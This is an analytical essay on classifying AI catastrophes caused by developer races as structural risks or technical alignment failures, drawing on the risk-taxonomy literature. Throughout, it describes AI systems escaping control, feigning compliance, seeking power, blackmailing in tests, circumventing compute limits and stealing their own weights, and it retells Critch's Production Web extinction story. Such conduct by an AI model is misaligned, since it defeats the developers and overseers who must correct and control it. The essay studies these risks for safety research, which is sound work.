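# Attributing AI catastrophe to race dynamics or to technical alignment failure

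## A solvable problem that rivals leave unsolved

Writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort possible disasters by cause. One cause is misalignment, in which a developer builds a powerful system that pursues something the developer did not intend, and nobody can stop it. Another is the conditions under which developers work, above all competition that pushes them to move faster than they think wise. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, described both in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It expected the technical danger and the disruption of rapid progress to compound each other, and it warned that competitive races could lead firms or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. When both causes contribute to a single disaster, it is unclear how to classify it. The choice affects which risks look largest and who is held responsible for the harm.

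A hypothetical case shows the difficulty of attribution. Two rival developers, A and B, each have a very capable system nearly ready for release. A method for aligning such systems works, but applying it takes another six months. Each developer's managers fear that the other will ship first if they wait, so both skip the method. One of the systems then escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. In the simplest version of the case, both developers know about the method, and neither would have skipped it without a rival.

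### The terms

The usual definition of alignment comes from the researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described the stereotypical misaligned system as one that works at cross purposes to humanity because it wants paperclips and people want human flourishing. The definition concerns motive and leaves out competence. A system that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges has made a mistake, but it is still aligned if it was trying to get that person what they wanted. Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. Still, it requires that the escaped system in the example case was pursuing something its developer did not want, rather than causing the same damage by mistake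 while trying to do what the developer wanted.

Misuse is different again. There a person deliberately turns a working system to a harmful end, and nobody at A or B does so.

Race dynamics are the pressure on rival developers or states to move faster, or take more risk, than they would without the rivalry. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal treatment, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each with a reason to skimp on safety in order to finish first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgments of 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" similarly and counts state-like actors among the racers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that when one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, the others feel pressure to match it. All of them then invest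 less in safety than they would like, and their relative positions hardly change. The same happens to A and B, who each give up the six months without gaining a lead.

The six months are the alignment cost, meaning the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Much of the literature calls this the alignment tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as added computation and time that slow development. The paper argues that racing developers undervalue the option to wait because they see coming second as a threat to their existence.

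There is a little experimental evidence on whether people in such a position behave like A and B. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a repeated game. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an Unsafe choice moved the player a step and a half and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 60 percent, and a player's measured taste for risk did not predict the choice. In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor they found was whether the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

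The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. In the fullest regressions, the coefficient on race position was statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The game also differs from the example case because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, while a catastrophe from A's system would hurt B too. The experiment is better evidence for the mutual fear in the example than for any estimate of how strong that fear is.

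### Why the question arises at intermediate difficulty

The case assumes that alignment is of intermediate difficulty, meaning that it fails by default but succeeds with enough time and effort, here six months of work. If systems came out aligned by default, A and B would lose little by skipping the method. If alignment were impossible, six months of work would not help them, and the only safe course would be not to build the system.

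In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew the best-known picture of this range of difficulty, a spectrum with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP (a famous open problem in theoretical computer science) and impossible. Anthropic's statement divides the same range into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

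Sammy Martin divided the spectrum more finely in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). He defines difficulty by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, and each technique builds on those at lower levels.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special: systems follow the commonsense meaning of their instructions or rewards |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
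| 3 | Human feedback plus feedback that AI systems generate |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps to supervise tasks that unaided people cannot judge |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that aligned AI systems help to improve through research |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects a system's internal processes |
| 7 | Contained experiments on dangerous systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory, ready in advance, of how AI systems generalise what they learn |
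| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible |

Up to level 3, a developer can rely on how a system behaves. Above level 3, Martin assumes that a system that earns perfect marks from human evaluators has probably learned to deceive them. His intermediate cases begin here. They require technical work on better oversight, as well as governance that gives the leading projects time to apply it. A and B have the technical work but lack the time. The scale measures only technical difficulty, and Martin treats the difficulty of getting through safely as a separate matter.

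A formula shows why time can count for so much in the middle of the range. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes the danger at any moment as

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a model of a given capability, k × speed is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's illustrative calibration, S grows by about 0.086 a month at a lab's normal level of safety research, so six months of research multiplies the hazard at any given capability by about 0.6. If h and k were close to zero, as at the easy end of Olah's spectrum, there would be almost no hazard to reduce. If research added nothing to S, as at the hopeless end, waiting would do harm because it would only lengthen the exposure to h.

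Nobody knows where on the range real alignment lies. In 2023 Martin thought GPT-4 and its contemporaries needed something between levels 2 and 3, but that was little evidence about stronger systems. More recently the alignment researcher Jan Leike told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not yet really superhuman. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates the person-years behind Olah's labels: 15,000 to 30,000 for steam-engine safety over about two centuries, and 3.3 to 3.7 million for Apollo and the rocketry that led up to it. It puts alignment research so far at between 3,600 and 27,000. Chatbots produced these estimates and disagreed widely, so they are good for orders of magnitude at best. The essay places alignment between the steam engine and Apollo, and expresses doubt that the work will be done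 in time. If that placement is right, the intermediate difficulty assumed in the example case is a fair guess about the actual problem.

### Hubinger and Dickens on the steam engine

Even if alignment is relatively easy, a developer might fail by hurrying. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, discusses this possibility in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). Hubinger thinks that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment is either trivial or about as hard as building the steam engine. Failure would still be possible, and "particularly embarrassing". But he thinks developers are "very much up to that challenge" and does not expect them to fail.

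Hubinger thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible, because developers have not yet had to oversee systems smarter than themselves. He also thinks long training on tasks such as running a business may select for systems that seek power and hide their aims. One remedy is to have AI systems do much of the alignment research, but he warns that this could take a while and that developers might not have the time if they are locked into a race.

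Michael Dickens responded to the optimistic half of this in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (December 2025). He points to Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769, left out the brakes, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Earlier steam devices had been pumps, which needed no brakes. Cugnot survived, but a developer who makes a comparable mistake with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, may not get a second attempt.

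Dickens describes two ways this could happen. In the first, a developer aligns one model, scales it up, and finds too late that the old techniques fail on the new one, though a little tinkering would have fixed them. In the second, a developer knows how to align superintelligence but rushes ahead without doing the work, either because it fears a competitor or because its chief executive wants more power. When the motive is fear, the second case is almost exactly that of A and B.

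Commenters objected that Dickens had misread the spectrum. One argued that if alignment techniques break without warning at the last step, then alignment is harder than the steam engine, and a charitable reader of Olah's graph would already have counted that difficulty. Another took the spectrum to measure total effort, such as person-hours, in which case a problem that takes little effort could still allow only one try. The objection has force against the story about techniques that fail on a stronger model, but it does not apply to the rushed developer, who by stipulation has a working method and does not use it. Hubinger's confidence therefore has to rest partly on how developers will behave under pressure, which cannot be established by evidence that the technical problem is easy.

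### Invented numbers for the case

The probabilities of catastrophe below are invented. They serve only to make the case easier to reason about and to keep the arithmetic the same in later arguments.

| Invented probability of catastrophe | Developers patient | Developers racing |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment easy | 1% | 2% |
| Alignment of intermediate difficulty | 3% | 30% |

A and B are in the lower right-hand cell. A patient developer facing the same technical problem runs a 3 percent risk, since even a method that works can go wrong when applied. Some readers will probably find the top row too optimistic. Dickens, for example, gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction from misalignment even if alignment is easy and the techniques carry over to superintelligence. The table omits the case where alignment is impossible, in which the risk would be high in both columns.

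Gan's model is a published parallel to the bottom row. Three labs go through the period in which AI comes to automate AI research and then surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule on how much computing power each may use for research, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4 percent. The technical danger, which Gan interprets as misalignment, follows the same equations in both versions. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as an input to a scenario. The gap is wider than in the invented table partly because the common rule adds more than four years, whereas A and B needed half a year. The model does show that a large gap of this kind follows from fairly ordinary assumptions about how safety knowledge builds up.

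### Two candidate labels

One possible label is "misalignment catastrophe", which fits how the harm came about. The escaped system was misaligned, meaning that it pursued something its developer did not want, and the step that A and B skipped was part of alignment engineering. Two aligned systems released in the same hurry might have caused other trouble, but they would not have caused this harm.

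The other candidate is "structural catastrophe", which arises from the incentives and environment in which actors compete. This label fits the decision that came before the harm. A and B had a working method but didn't use it because of what each expected the other to do. More careful managers at A would still have had to worry about B's release date.

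## What makes a risk structural

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, brought the word "structural" into discussions of AI risk. Most analysts at the time divided the dangers into misuse and accidents. An accident was any harm from a system that behaved in a way nobody intended, such as the escaped system in the example case or a self-driving car that misread the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that analysts who divide risks this way tend to look only at the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers then focus on the same step by writing guidelines for engineers, restricting dangerous technology and punishing culprits, although the chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

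### The steps before the accident

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" to mean the environment and incentives in which people act. Social scientists contrast it with agency, the conduct of a particular person or organisation. Someone who studies misuse imagines a malicious user with other motives or without access, and someone who studies accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that changing one agent could greatly reduce the chance of harm. An analyst who takes the structural view assumes that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. In the example case, A's release corresponds to the trigger, and the rivalry and the six months that the alignment method takes correspond to the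 steep slope.

The influence runs in two directions. In the first, AI changes the structure. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state find another's missiles and submarines, both would have reason to escalate early in a crisis, and a war could follow without any AI system fighting or malfunctioning. The article compares this to the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

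In the second direction, existing political and economic conditions shape how people build and use AI. These conditions can cause harms that at first look like plain accidents, and the article's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. It also cites Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed. A's managers reason about B in much the same way.

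The example case belongs mainly to the second direction, since the rivalry leads both developers to release systems they could have made safer. The first direction also contributes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want analysts to check whether a technology makes competition look winner-take-all and whether it creates new trade-offs between safety and performance. Very capable AI might do both for A and B, by making second place look worthless and by putting a developer that takes time for alignment at a disadvantage.

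On this first use of the term, the catastrophe is structural, but it is also an accident in the older sense, because the two researchers offered the structural view as a complement to the other two views. They wanted analysts to look further back along the chain of causes, and they did not deny that the last step was a technical failure.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) soon narrowed the term to AI's broad effects on society and its institutions, such as joblessness, military conflict and threats to political institutions. The paper discusses at length how competition erodes safety, but it calls this a collective action problem, meaning that each company would prefer everyone to be careful but has too little reason to be careful alone. In the paper's terms, A and B have a collective action problem that ends in a safety failure,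 and the risk is not structural.

Askell and colleagues also note that a race of this kind needs at least a moderate advantage in being first, and that in many markets the later entrant does better. If A and B overestimate the value of shipping first, part of the pressure comes from a mistaken belief, and better information might relieve it without any change in the market.

### Perspective or category

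Clarke and Whittlestone argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that there is no need for a list of structural risks, which would be hard to draw up if accidents can have structural causes. They treat structure primarily as a perspective, which involves examining how incentives make people, even competent and well-meaning people, more likely to do things that end in harm. Anyone can examine any risk this way, so they think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, or how much priority "structural risk" should get. They say the boundaries had confused them most when a familiar accident risk had structural causes, such as when a developer has an incentive to skimp on safety mechanisms, as A and B both do.

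They suggest asking how important structural causes are for a given risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures, rather than what share of the risk is structural. The example case, with its invented numbers, shows why this is better. The racing developers run a risk of 30 percent. Patient developers facing the same technical problem would run a risk of 3 percent, so one could say that 90 percent of the risk is structural. But if alignment were easy, the racing developers would run a risk of 2 percent, so by the same reasoning 93 percent of the risk is technical. Each figure is a fair measure of how much one change would help, but they cannot both be shares of the same risk because they add up to more than 100 percent.

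Clarke and Whittlestone also give a reason for looking at the slope that was only implicit in the 2019 article. Many hikers could set off an avalanche, so preventing it hiker by hiker would mean stopping all of them. This argument gets stronger as the number of developers grows. With only A and B in the race, persuading both managers is difficult but plausible, and a mediator might do it in a week. With thirty developers in several countries, nobody could rely on persuasion alone.

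The pair prefer to speak of a perspective, but they also distinguish two narrower categories, which match the two directions in the 2019 article. The first is AI risks with structural causes. The second is risks that AI contributes to, even though the final harm need not involve AI, such as nuclear war after deterrence breaks down, or monopoly in industries where AI favours large firms. Both categories can include accidents and misuse.

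The example case falls into the first category, and so do some published stories of alignment failure, in which competition leads capable people to hand more and more control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise keep up. Clarke and Whittlestone see neither malice nor incompetence in those stories, and so count them as neither misuse nor accident. A and B are harder to place. They had a working method and knowingly chose not to use it, which seems worse than bad luck. One commenter on the post objected to the word "accident" for a similar reason, arguing that engineers who put looking good ahead of safety have made a decision.

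Clarke and Whittlestone allow in a footnote that structural risks could be defined as those in which structural causes matter most, but they warn that the boundaries would be vague. One of them went further in a later reply, saying that the scheme now seemed mostly to add confusing abstraction. Things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often through a mixture, and it is unclear what it would mean for a risk to be "mostly" one of them. In the example case, the race raises the risk tenfold and the technical difficulty raises it fifteenfold, so the case would pass any sensible threshold for a structural category and the matching threshold for a technical one. On this second use, both labels apply, but they don't assign a proportion of the risk to either cause.

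### Whether one developer could have prevented it

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines structural risk much more strictly. It describes how the company hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most mental work. The paper splits the old accident category into misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and mistakes, where the system does not know it is causing harm. Its other two categories are misuse and structural risks, and it leaves structural risks to others to solve.

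The paper's opening summary defines structural risks as harms that arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. Dafoe, a co-author, had assumed in a 2019 article with Zwetsloot that in many situations a change in one agent would make little difference. The paper turns that assumption into a condition that a harm must meet to count as structural.

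To apply it, suppose A's system was the one that escaped, and imagine that A's chief executive had insisted on the extra six months. The outcome would then depend on B.

- B waits as well. It had skipped the method only because it feared A, and it can see that A has stopped. Both developers align their systems, and the catastrophe very probably does not happen. A change in one person's behaviour was enough, so the harm was not structural.
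- B ships anyway. Its unaligned system escapes and causes a catastrophe much like the first. Changing A alone was not enough, so the harm was structural.

The example case as first described does not settle which of these is true. It stipulates that neither developer would have skipped the method without a rival, but B would still have a rival if A delayed. B might be relieved by the delay, or it might see a chance to win. The verdict therefore depends on how likely B was to ship anyway.

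Under this definition, the classification depends on what B would have done in a situation that never arose. The defect in A's system, the pressure A's managers felt, and the damage are the same in both versions. An investigator with access to every document and employee at A might still be unable to classify the disaster. And if B would have waited, the catastrophe does not count as structural, even though it happened only because the two companies were afraid of each other.

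The definition is still useful to someone deciding where to intervene. If B would have waited, a regulator can prevent the catastrophe by getting A to slow down and letting B see that it has. If B would have shipped, the regulator has to deal with both. More rivals make it more likely that at least one would ship, so crowded races will tend to count as structural more often than two-way races. The definition seems a sensible guide to whether reforming one developer is enough, but it is poor at identifying whether competition caused the failure.

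The definition also leaves open how broadly to describe the harm. If "the harm" means the particular catastrophe that A's system caused, then aligning A's system would always have prevented it, and the risk from a race like this one could never be structural. B matters only if "the harm" means any catastrophe of this kind, whichever system causes it. The broader reading is probably intended, since the definition is meant to pick out problems that a single developer cannot fix.

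Later in the same paper, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose cause unfolds so slowly that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. Their examples include AI companions that draw people away from their relationships, growing inequality, and a gradual transfer of political and economic responsibility to machines. Under this description, B's plans are irrelevant. A capable system that escapes control to pursue its own aim presumably knows that it is doing harm its developer never wanted, so the example case is misalignment and fails the first condition for being structural.

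The two definitions also differ on whether a case can be both misaligned and structural. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and they expect many real scenarios to be mixtures. One such mixture is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Under the opening definition, the example case can be both misaligned and structural, provided B would have shipped. The later definition rules this out because it doesn't count a harm that an AI system intends as structural.

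### Races and rogue systems as separate sources

A fourth approach treats competition as a separate category. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides catastrophic risk into four sources, each with its own type of cause: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental or structural), organisational failures (accidental) and rogue AI (internal). These types draw on an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The paper's conclusion calls the four sources "proximate causes", a term that in risk writing loosely means the last step before the harm.

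At first, the risks from an AI race and from rogue AI look easy to tell apart. The paper lists autonomous weapons, automated warfare, mass unemployment and growing dependence on AI under the race, and systems that pursue a flawed measure of success, drift towards new goals, seek power or deceive their developers under rogue AI. It illustrates deception with a story about a company that tests its new system extensively and keeps training it until it passes. The system has only learned to appear compliant, and it pursues its own aims once shutting it down has become too costly. The story includes no rival, and the company does not skip any tests to save time, so the internal cause operates here without a race.

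A rogue system produced by a race is harder to classify, because competition is already part of the argument that rogue AI is a risk. Hendrycks and colleagues summarise their case for worrying about power-seeking systems in three premises: first, people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents; second, imperfectly controlled agents are probably easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and developers may deploy them anyway, partly because of competition; and third, some of those agents will seek power over humans.

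Later, when discussing how the risks connect, the same paper describes a scenario very close to the example case. An intense race and weak safety practices lead a research team to mistake gains in capability for gains in safety. Systems improve faster, leaving less time to learn how to control them, and a developer releases one and loses control of it. The scenario differs from the example case mainly in whether the developers know what they have left out. Hendrycks and colleagues say the race increases the chance of a loss of control, and they do not assign the catastrophe to one of their four headings.

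If "proximate" means nearest to the harm, the answer has to be rogue AI, because A's system escaped after the managers had made their decision. But then it is hard to see what could belong under the race, since a race does harm only through what a person or a machine later does under pressure. The paper's introduction describes the four headings better, as "risk sources that warrant intervention". The example case warrants two interventions, one in the technology and one in the competition, so it can go under both headings. If only one heading is allowed, rogue AI is the better choice.

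Other classifications place competition differently. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats it as a risk factor within an argument about misalignment. Releasing a system that may seek power can be rational for one developer and bad for society, much as burning coal can be. On this view, A and B produce a misalignment catastrophe that competition made more likely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* separates race dynamics from both misalignment and its category of systemic risks, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Several of the schemes listed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) have one heading for malfunction or loss of control, another for systemic or societal harm, and none for racing.

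These differences already affect how people describe the behaviour of current systems. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an anonymous expert considers competitive dynamics a major factor when a chatbot says whatever will keep its user engaged. Shah and colleagues list a closely related behaviour, agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed, as an example of misalignment. Both descriptions could be right, because companies compete for users' attention and a system trained on people's approval may learn to flatter them.

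### Alignment failure called "structural"

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) gives "structural" a new meaning, unrelated to rivalry between developers. It starts from the fact that language models learn from written records of how people treat one another, which include cooperation and kindness but also sanctions, unequal treaties and threats. The paper treats blackmail as an extreme form of ordinary bargaining in which one side has most of the leverage, so a model that blackmails someone in a simulated test is reproducing a pattern it learned from people. Training on human feedback makes cooperative patterns more prominent but does not remove the coercive ones, which can return when a model is under pressure.

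A single developer with no competitors and ten years to spare would still train on the same human record. The paper's title therefore doesn't support blaming races for AI catastrophes. If the paper affects the example case at all, it affects the technical side. Sornette and colleagues think any suppression of such behaviour is conditional and fragile. If they are right, the method that A and B skipped might have worked less well than the case assumes.

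### When the labels exclude each other

Under most of these uses, the example case can be both structural and an alignment failure. This is true of the 2019 article, of Clarke and Whittlestone, and of DeepMind's opening definition if B would have shipped anyway. We have to choose between the labels only under DeepMind's later wording, or if we treat the four sources in Hendrycks and colleagues as mutually exclusive categories. The case loses the structural label under DeepMind's later wording, and also under the exclusive categories if "proximate" has its usual meaning. It would lose the misalignment label only if someone attributed the catastrophe entirely to the race, and the account in Hendrycks and colleagues of how races lead to a loss of control gives no reason to do that.

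## What makes a failure an alignment failure

People who say that "alignment failed" in the example case could mean any of three things:

- The system had a goal that its developer did not intend.
- Nobody knew an adequate method for giving it the right goal.
- Somebody knew an adequate method and did not apply it.

The example case involves an unintended goal and an unused method, but not a missing method, since both developers know of one that works.

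Other cases combine the claims differently. The deceptive system in the story by Hendrycks and colleagues had an unintended goal, and nobody at its company seems to have had a method that would have caught the problem. The patient developers in the invented table have a method and use it, but if they are unlucky, their system still ends up with an unintended goal. Developers can also skip the method and avoid a catastrophe, as happens in seven races out of ten when the risk is 30 percent.

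If nobody had an alignment method, the obvious remedy is more research to find one, but if somebody had one and didn't use it, it makes more sense to find out why. Someone who hears only that alignment failed will probably assume that researchers hadn't solved the problem, though in the example they had.

### The argument for the misalignment label

The argument for calling the catastrophe one of misalignment is short.

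1. The escaped system was trying to do something its designers did not want.
2. A system that tries to do what its designers do not want is misaligned.
3. A catastrophe that a misaligned system causes by pursuing its goal is a misalignment catastrophe.
4. The example case is therefore a misalignment catastrophe.

Premise 1 is true by stipulation, but one might doubt that A's managers "did not want" a result they could foresee. The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) asked whether "intend" meant that developers sought an outcome, or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. He was writing in the discussion under his post on existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. If A's managers knew about the 30 percent risk, they chose to gamble, and in the looser sense they intended to run that risk. Premise 1 still holds, because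 it concerns the goal their system went on to pursue, which they did not choose.

Premise 2 is close to Christiano's definition of alignment. It does not depend on how the system got its goal, so a system is equally misaligned whether its developer had no alignment method, applied one badly, or skipped one to save time.

Premise 3, the easiest to misread, is acceptable as a description of how the harm came about. Suppose a hospital patient dies of an infection because the ward was too busy to give a common antibiotic. A doctor could correctly write "infection" on the death certificate, but it would be wrong to conclude that medicine had no treatment. Similarly, the argument shows that the system had an unintended goal, but not whether a method for preventing this was missing or unused.

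### Byrnes and Krueger on the safety manual

In the comments on Krueger's post, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes saw a "pretty solid" line between an AGI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does things they never wanted. Krueger wanted people to stop dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, partly because he thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. Byrnes agreed that the two categories leave things out, but he would still group all the bad outcomes of unintended behaviour together, however negligent or reckless the people involved had been.

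On this test, A's hurry makes no difference. The catastrophe counts as unintended because the system did something A never wanted. Byrnes also classifies scenarios in which a power-seeking AGI kills everyone as unintended. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, reached a similar verdict about a would-be dictator who builds an AI to seize power and fails to align it. He would count that as an accident, because what you wanted from an AI doesn't matter if you are completely unable to get it. By the same reasoning, A's motive for skipping the method would be irrelevant.

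Byrnes's test concerns what the system is doing rather than the final outcome. He imagined two countries at war, each with an AGI that its generals want to use to win, even if that means killing enemy citizens and bystanders. Between them, the two AGIs kill everyone. Krueger thought it would be odd to say that the designers intended this. Byrnes replied that each AGI was doing what its generals wanted, so the disaster involved neither unintended behaviour nor misuse. Rivalry leads to catastrophe both in this war and in the example case, but only the example case involves a system with a goal its developer did not want. The test can therefore distinguish disasters caused by rivalry alone from those that also involve a misaligned system.

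The two men also argued about Byrnes's chart of a single team trying to build a single AGI without causing an unintended catastrophe. According to the chart, the team needs a manual (a technical plan that would lead to an aligned AGI), and everyone has to follow it. A and B have the manual but don't follow it.

One of Krueger's two objections was that the chart was based on the assumption that there was a manual, or at least that people should aim to write one, when they could agree not to build the dangerous technology at all. He thought "never build AGI" would be much easier to coordinate around than "don't build it until you can do so safely". He did not explain why, but one possible reason is that a rival can more easily check whether a system exists than whether its developer spent six months aligning it properly.

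His other objection was that the chart separated "coordination problems" from "everyone follows the manual", as if they were different obstacles. Byrnes agreed in substance, and said he had thought it obvious that everyone could follow the manual only if they also avoided coordination problems and bad decisions. But he still wanted a manual, because he thought delay would only postpone the need for one, and because people could also use it to learn which ways of building AGI were safer and agree to avoid the others.

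The objection about coordination is right about A and B, since only their fear of each other keeps them from following the manual. But the two obstacles are not always the same. The ambitious chief executive Dickens imagines could ignore the manual even without a rival. So when a method goes unused, we know that somebody failed to follow the manual, but we need more evidence to decide whether competition was the reason.

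### Martin's boundary

Sammy Martin draws a boundary that might seem to put A and B outside alignment failure. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), a follow-up to his ten-level scale, discusses systems that pursue crude proxies for what people value, such as user engagement or reported satisfaction. When a system picks up such a proxy in training without anyone wanting it to, Martin treats this as a typical alignment failure at the three easiest levels of his scale. But if developers knowingly hand decisions to systems with bad proxy goals because of commercial pressure or a race, he says that this "is not an alignment failure", and he leaves such deployment choices out of his scale. His reason is that a competitive race to the bottom can happen with aligned AI, however hard or easy alignment is.

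A's managers also act knowingly and under pressure when they skip a known method, but they do not know what goal their system has, and they never decided to put a system with that goal in charge of anything. Martin's reason does not apply here either, because this catastrophe required a misaligned system.

Martin's discussion of the easy levels also suggests that he would count the example as an alignment failure. He says that ordinary human feedback is enough at those levels, but that developers have to apply it carefully. He describes an AI system meant to do research on its own, which tried to get around limits on its computing use because its objective rewarded finishing research and included no constraint on resources. The developers did not need a new technique to prevent this, so for Martin an alignment failure can happen even when people already have the techniques they need.

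The example case is closer to Martin's boundary than it first appears. Suppose A's engineers had tested the unaligned system and told the managers exactly what it would pursue, such as ever more computing power for itself. If the managers released it anyway, they would be knowingly handing decisions to a system with a bad goal, and Martin would not call the result an alignment failure, even if the system and the damage were the same as before. It seems awkward that better testing at A could take the catastrophe out of the category. Christiano's definition avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the developer foresaw.

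Martin's own table also blurs the boundary. At level 2, where human feedback is enough to align a system, he says widely used systems might still learn crude and antisocial proxies "for structural reasons". He lists structural failures in the same entry as misspecified rewards, and his examples include the Production Web, a story about competing automated companies.

### Whether cost is part of the difficulty

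Whether A and B had an adequate method also depends on what "adequate" means. They did if the method only has to work when someone applies it, but perhaps not if a developer must be able to use it and still compete with a rival.

Several people use the more demanding meaning. Christiano says that people in one of his stories deploy misaligned systems because they knew of no alternative that was "similarly useful". A commenter on the Production Web argued that aligned AI might have to compete with unaligned AI already in use, in which case making it safe must not make it less capable. The commenter suspected that this was impossible in its strictest form, so aligned systems would need a head start. Martin defines the alignment problem as aligning powerful systems well enough that people can be confident those systems will be able to reduce the risks from misused or unaligned ones. If A finished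 an aligned system months after B's unaligned one had escaped, A's system would probably come too late to reduce those risks.

On this view, researchers had not finished solving the technical problem when they gave A and B a method that took six months. A method that took six days would have been a better solution, and both companies would probably have used it.

The trouble with the view is that rivals help to decide what is too expensive. The cost has two parts:

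cost of applying the method = months of delay × loss per month of delay

Suppose A's managers will accept a loss of up to 12 units, whatever the units are. With B close behind, each month of delay costs them 5 units, so a six-month method costs 30 and they skip it. If researchers cut the method to two months, it costs 10 and the managers use it. If instead an agreement with B lowers the loss to 1 unit a month, the original method costs 6 and they use that. (These numbers are invented too.)

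It seems better to split the loss caused by a slow alignment method, counting the months it takes as part of how hard alignment is and the loss per month as part of the race. Counting the whole loss as technical difficulty would make alignment harder whenever a new company entered the market, even though the engineers' task stayed the same. If we counted none of it, a method that takes fifty years would be as good as one that takes a week. With the split, the method's length is a real technical shortcoming, but A and B still had a method that worked.

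### Critch's Production Web

The most developed dispute over what counts as an alignment failure began on 31 March 2021, when the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" describes a world with several powerful actors who use AI. In his main story, the Production Web, humanity dies out without any single person, company or machine causing it.

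1. Researchers publish a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build software that advises managers, and managers soon let it do almost all of their work.
2. The software spreads through nearly every industry. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the others feel pressure to do the same.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and other sectors begin to trade with each other. Together they form a web that can keep producing without any outside company. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the workers at most of these companies.
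4. Each company in effect maximises production in its sector, though its true objective is a large, opaque network of parameters. People get a great wealth of cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can show a court that the companies are doing harm, because consumers are doing so well.
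6. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives do not include human survival. By then the facilities are well defended and people depend on them.
7. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In one variation, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict regulations loosen them or lose importance. In a much faster version, automated trading organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories in the second year. People die out in every version because the competitive pressure to produce is the same.

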